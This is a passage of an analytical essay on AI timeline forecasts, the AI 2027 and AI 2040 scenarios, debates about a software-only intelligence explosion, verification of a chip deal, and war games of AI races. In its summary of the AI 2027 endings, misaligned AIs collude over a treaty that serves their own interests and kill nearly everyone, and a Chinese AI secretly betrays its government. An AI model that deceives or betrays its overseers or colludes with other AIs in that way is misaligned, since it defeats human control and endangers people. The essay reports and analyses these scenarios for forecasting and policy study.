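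In December 2025 the same group released a new model with later dates. Its central dates are May 2031 for an AI that automates coding and July 2034, 38 months later, for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026). Isshiki attributes the later dates to physical limits such as shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030, and that he said the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

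The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This is a more demanding milestone than automated coding, requiring an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

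METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before prompted the November revision. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used this to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation then gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for the speedup from AI.

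Small differences in an assumed growth rate also lead to large differences in a forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe their favourite method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, subtract one, and assume that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. Suppose AI now makes programmers three times as fast as they would be without it, so the starting number is 2. In two years, AI will make them 33 times as fast if that number doubles every six months, but only about 14 times as fast if it doubles every nine months.

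### The disagreement in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved to much earlier dates that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AIs have become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research consists largely of such problems. Unlike a mathematician, who wants to understand why something is true, an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. Patel also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

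Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil at 10–20%. They disagree mostly about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, each improvement speeds up the next, and ten years of progress happen in perhaps six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it a high probability. His median for full automation is 2040, although in April 2025 he argued on Patel's podcast that AGI was three decades away.

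If ten years of progress took six months, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth five years at the old pace. If Erdil is right that the supply of chips limits research, the company's advantage would be much smaller, and governments could reduce it further by controlling that supply. A single actor therefore has a real chance only under Kokotajlo's forecast. But both thought that even the lower probability was high enough to require a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty.

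Others who follow the evidence closely are somewhere in between. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and warns against plans that work only if everything happens that year. The economist Robin Hanson is much more doubtful. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that the speed-up METR measured may be a one-off, or that companies may have tuned their models to the tests. He also thinks that AIs far better than people at coding would do little to upset the balance of power if many companies sold similar ones.

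### How one path can be both gradual and rapid

A laboratory's AIs might improve in many small steps, from the level of ordinary researchers in January to superintelligence in December, while the laboratory keeps each version to itself for six months. This takeoff would be gradual in the sense that it has no sudden jumps, but rapid in calendar time. It would fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because the economy would have had no time to double.

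Sarma and colleagues point out that Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions of takeoff can give different answers about its speed if the fastest progress happens inside laboratories. They think even *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, since reaching AGI soon doesn't imply a jump afterwards. In many versions of Davidson's model, AI has already transformed the world by the time it reaches human level.

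Takeoff is the speed at which AI capabilities improve, and diffusion is the speed at which the economy adopts them. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that they expect diffusion to lag capabilities by decades. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A forecast of gradual economic change therefore doesn't establish how far a laboratory's unreleased models can get ahead of everyone else's, which is what matters for a pivotal act.

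The disagreement is partly substantive. Some researchers think that diminishing returns or shortages of hardware and data will keep superintelligence a decade or more away even after AIs can do all AI research. In that case, a pivotal act would require a lead of many calendar years.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has written two detailed scenarios. *AI 2027* was a forecast in which each step was meant to be the most likely continuation of the last. The project released *AI 2040* in July 2026 and called it a recommendation in the announcement. The scenario assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other countries, including China, pursue their interests as usual.

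| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Nine months from superhuman programmers to superintelligence | Genius-level AI in the mid-2030s, superintelligence in 2040 |
| Leading AIs | One American company's, with a Chinese company's about two months behind | Many companies', all under the same ceiling |
| Who could act alone | The American company, backed by its government | Nobody, unless someone breaks the deal |
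| Who makes the deal | In effect, two superintelligences | Governments, before superintelligence exists |

*AI 2027* has two endings, which branch when the leading company finds signs that its best AI is misaligned. In one, a committee of company leaders and government officials keeps using the AI because it fears losing the company's two-month lead. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace treaty that actually serves their own interests, and by 2030 they have killed nearly everyone.

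In the other ending, described in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the committee slows down. The company brings in outside researchers and goes back to AIs whose reasoning people can read. It then builds a superintelligence that serves the committee, while China has a weaker, misaligned one. The public deal gives China resources in space, but the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government for a share of them. This is close to a pivotal act by the committee, except that the committee makes a deal with its one serious rival instead of disabling it. In both endings, AIs make the kind of deal Yudkowsky predicted, at people's expense.

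People in *AI 2027* fail to cooperate because they have a few months, a tiny lead and no way to check on each other. *AI 2040* changes all three conditions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer helped with both scenarios, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. China accepts partly because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The agreement doesn't depend on trust, because few companies can design or make the chips, sales records show where most of them went, and *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

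The two governments then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pausing for some years when AIs match the greatest human experts and using those AIs' work to solve alignment. They can't pause forever, because treaties decay, the hidden project continues, and better algorithms eventually let people train dangerous AIs on a few machines.

This is a slowdown only compared with the alternative. In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year on average. Such rapid growth tempts each country to outgrow the other. If America grew 150% a year and China 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore also have to confine the fastest-growing industries to zones that both can watch.

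### A slowdown that makes takeoff faster

Davidson's main objection to *AI 2040* is that its deal holds back software while the world keeps building chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the extra chips to dry wood piled up inside a city trying to keep out a fire. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

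| If the deal breaks down in | Computing power | Speed of explosion | A one-year explosion now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

The estimate of five matters a lot. If ten times the computing power only doubled the speed, the explosion in 2040 would still take about three weeks. Either way, the deal would have made it much easier for someone to act alone, which it was meant to prevent. Whoever cheated could get a decisive strategic advantage before anybody reacted, and fear that somebody else might cheat would be a reason to cheat first.

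The scenario's solution is for each side to keep its data centres where the other can destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would protect a government that cheated, since the other would lose its own data centres if it bombed the cheat's. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the economy, and the cheat might already have copied its AI elsewhere. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AIs carry out the threat without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but also the chance to correct a false alarm.

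Davidson would rather ban new chips and let software improve slowly. But software leaks to secret projects far more easily than chips do, and the AIs might reason in ways that people can't read. Davidson also worries that *AI 2040* helps China. Before the deal, China has 8% of the world's AI computing power and America has 80%. By 2040 China has 20% and America has 35%, so China would be in a much better position if the race restarted.

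One of the scenario's authors agrees that a badly managed slowdown can make a later takeoff more dangerous. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years. That figure doesn't account for whether governments would do this, which is the hard part.

Objections like Davidson's are the best argument for writing scenarios in such detail, because they address specifics, such as data centres in Mongolia, that a proposal for "an international agreement on AI" would leave out. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny", and it has changed his own mind. He told Lawfare in August that he had possibly been wrong to have nothing important happen before the deal with China, because serious regulation at home would probably come first and make a deal easier. A reader of the announcement noticed that the scenario also omits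 the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies.

A scenario can't show how likely its ending is. If it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true. Two scenarios that agree aren't independent evidence if their writers have consulted each other. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) consulted a panel of outside experts for its AI scenarios, but it also took informal advice from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

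### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

In a war game, players with opposing aims choose what happens next, so no single writer controls the story. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 war games while writing *AI 2027*, and the summary that Manuel reposted lists war games among the scenario's sources.

The best-documented series is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Avin and colleagues had earlier tested a version of the game at more than 30 events, with between three and 70 participants. Teams play large AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Each round, they choose what research and policies to pursue, openly or in secret, and the organisers decide what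 happens, partly by rolling dice.

Races repeatedly made the games less stable, and AI caused serious disruption well before anyone had the most powerful kind. Teams often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to sustain. Weak cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Players formed coalitions, but these were unreliable, and the recurring patterns in the paper's summary don't include one team successfully stopping all the others.

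That fits the arguments against a lone pivotal act, but the game's designers strongly influenced the result. No team will stay far ahead if the rules let stolen research spread quickly, but one probably will if the leader gets a bonus for using its AI to do research. If, under the rules, a careless superintelligence causes a disaster on four of the six faces of a die, about two thirds of careless launches will end badly whatever the teams do, and the number of bad endings will only reflect the odds the designers chose. The designers also use the game to teach people about the dangers of racing, so they have a reason to write rules that punish racing.

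Players' moves are more informative than how their games end. If teams keep stealing models or breaking agreements that had looked secure, real governments should expect similar attempts. An organiser could learn more by running many games with the same rules and changing only the size of the leader's head start. If teams with a long head start tried to act alone much more often than teams with a short one, that would be some evidence about how people respond to a lead, at least in a short game with no real risk of attack.
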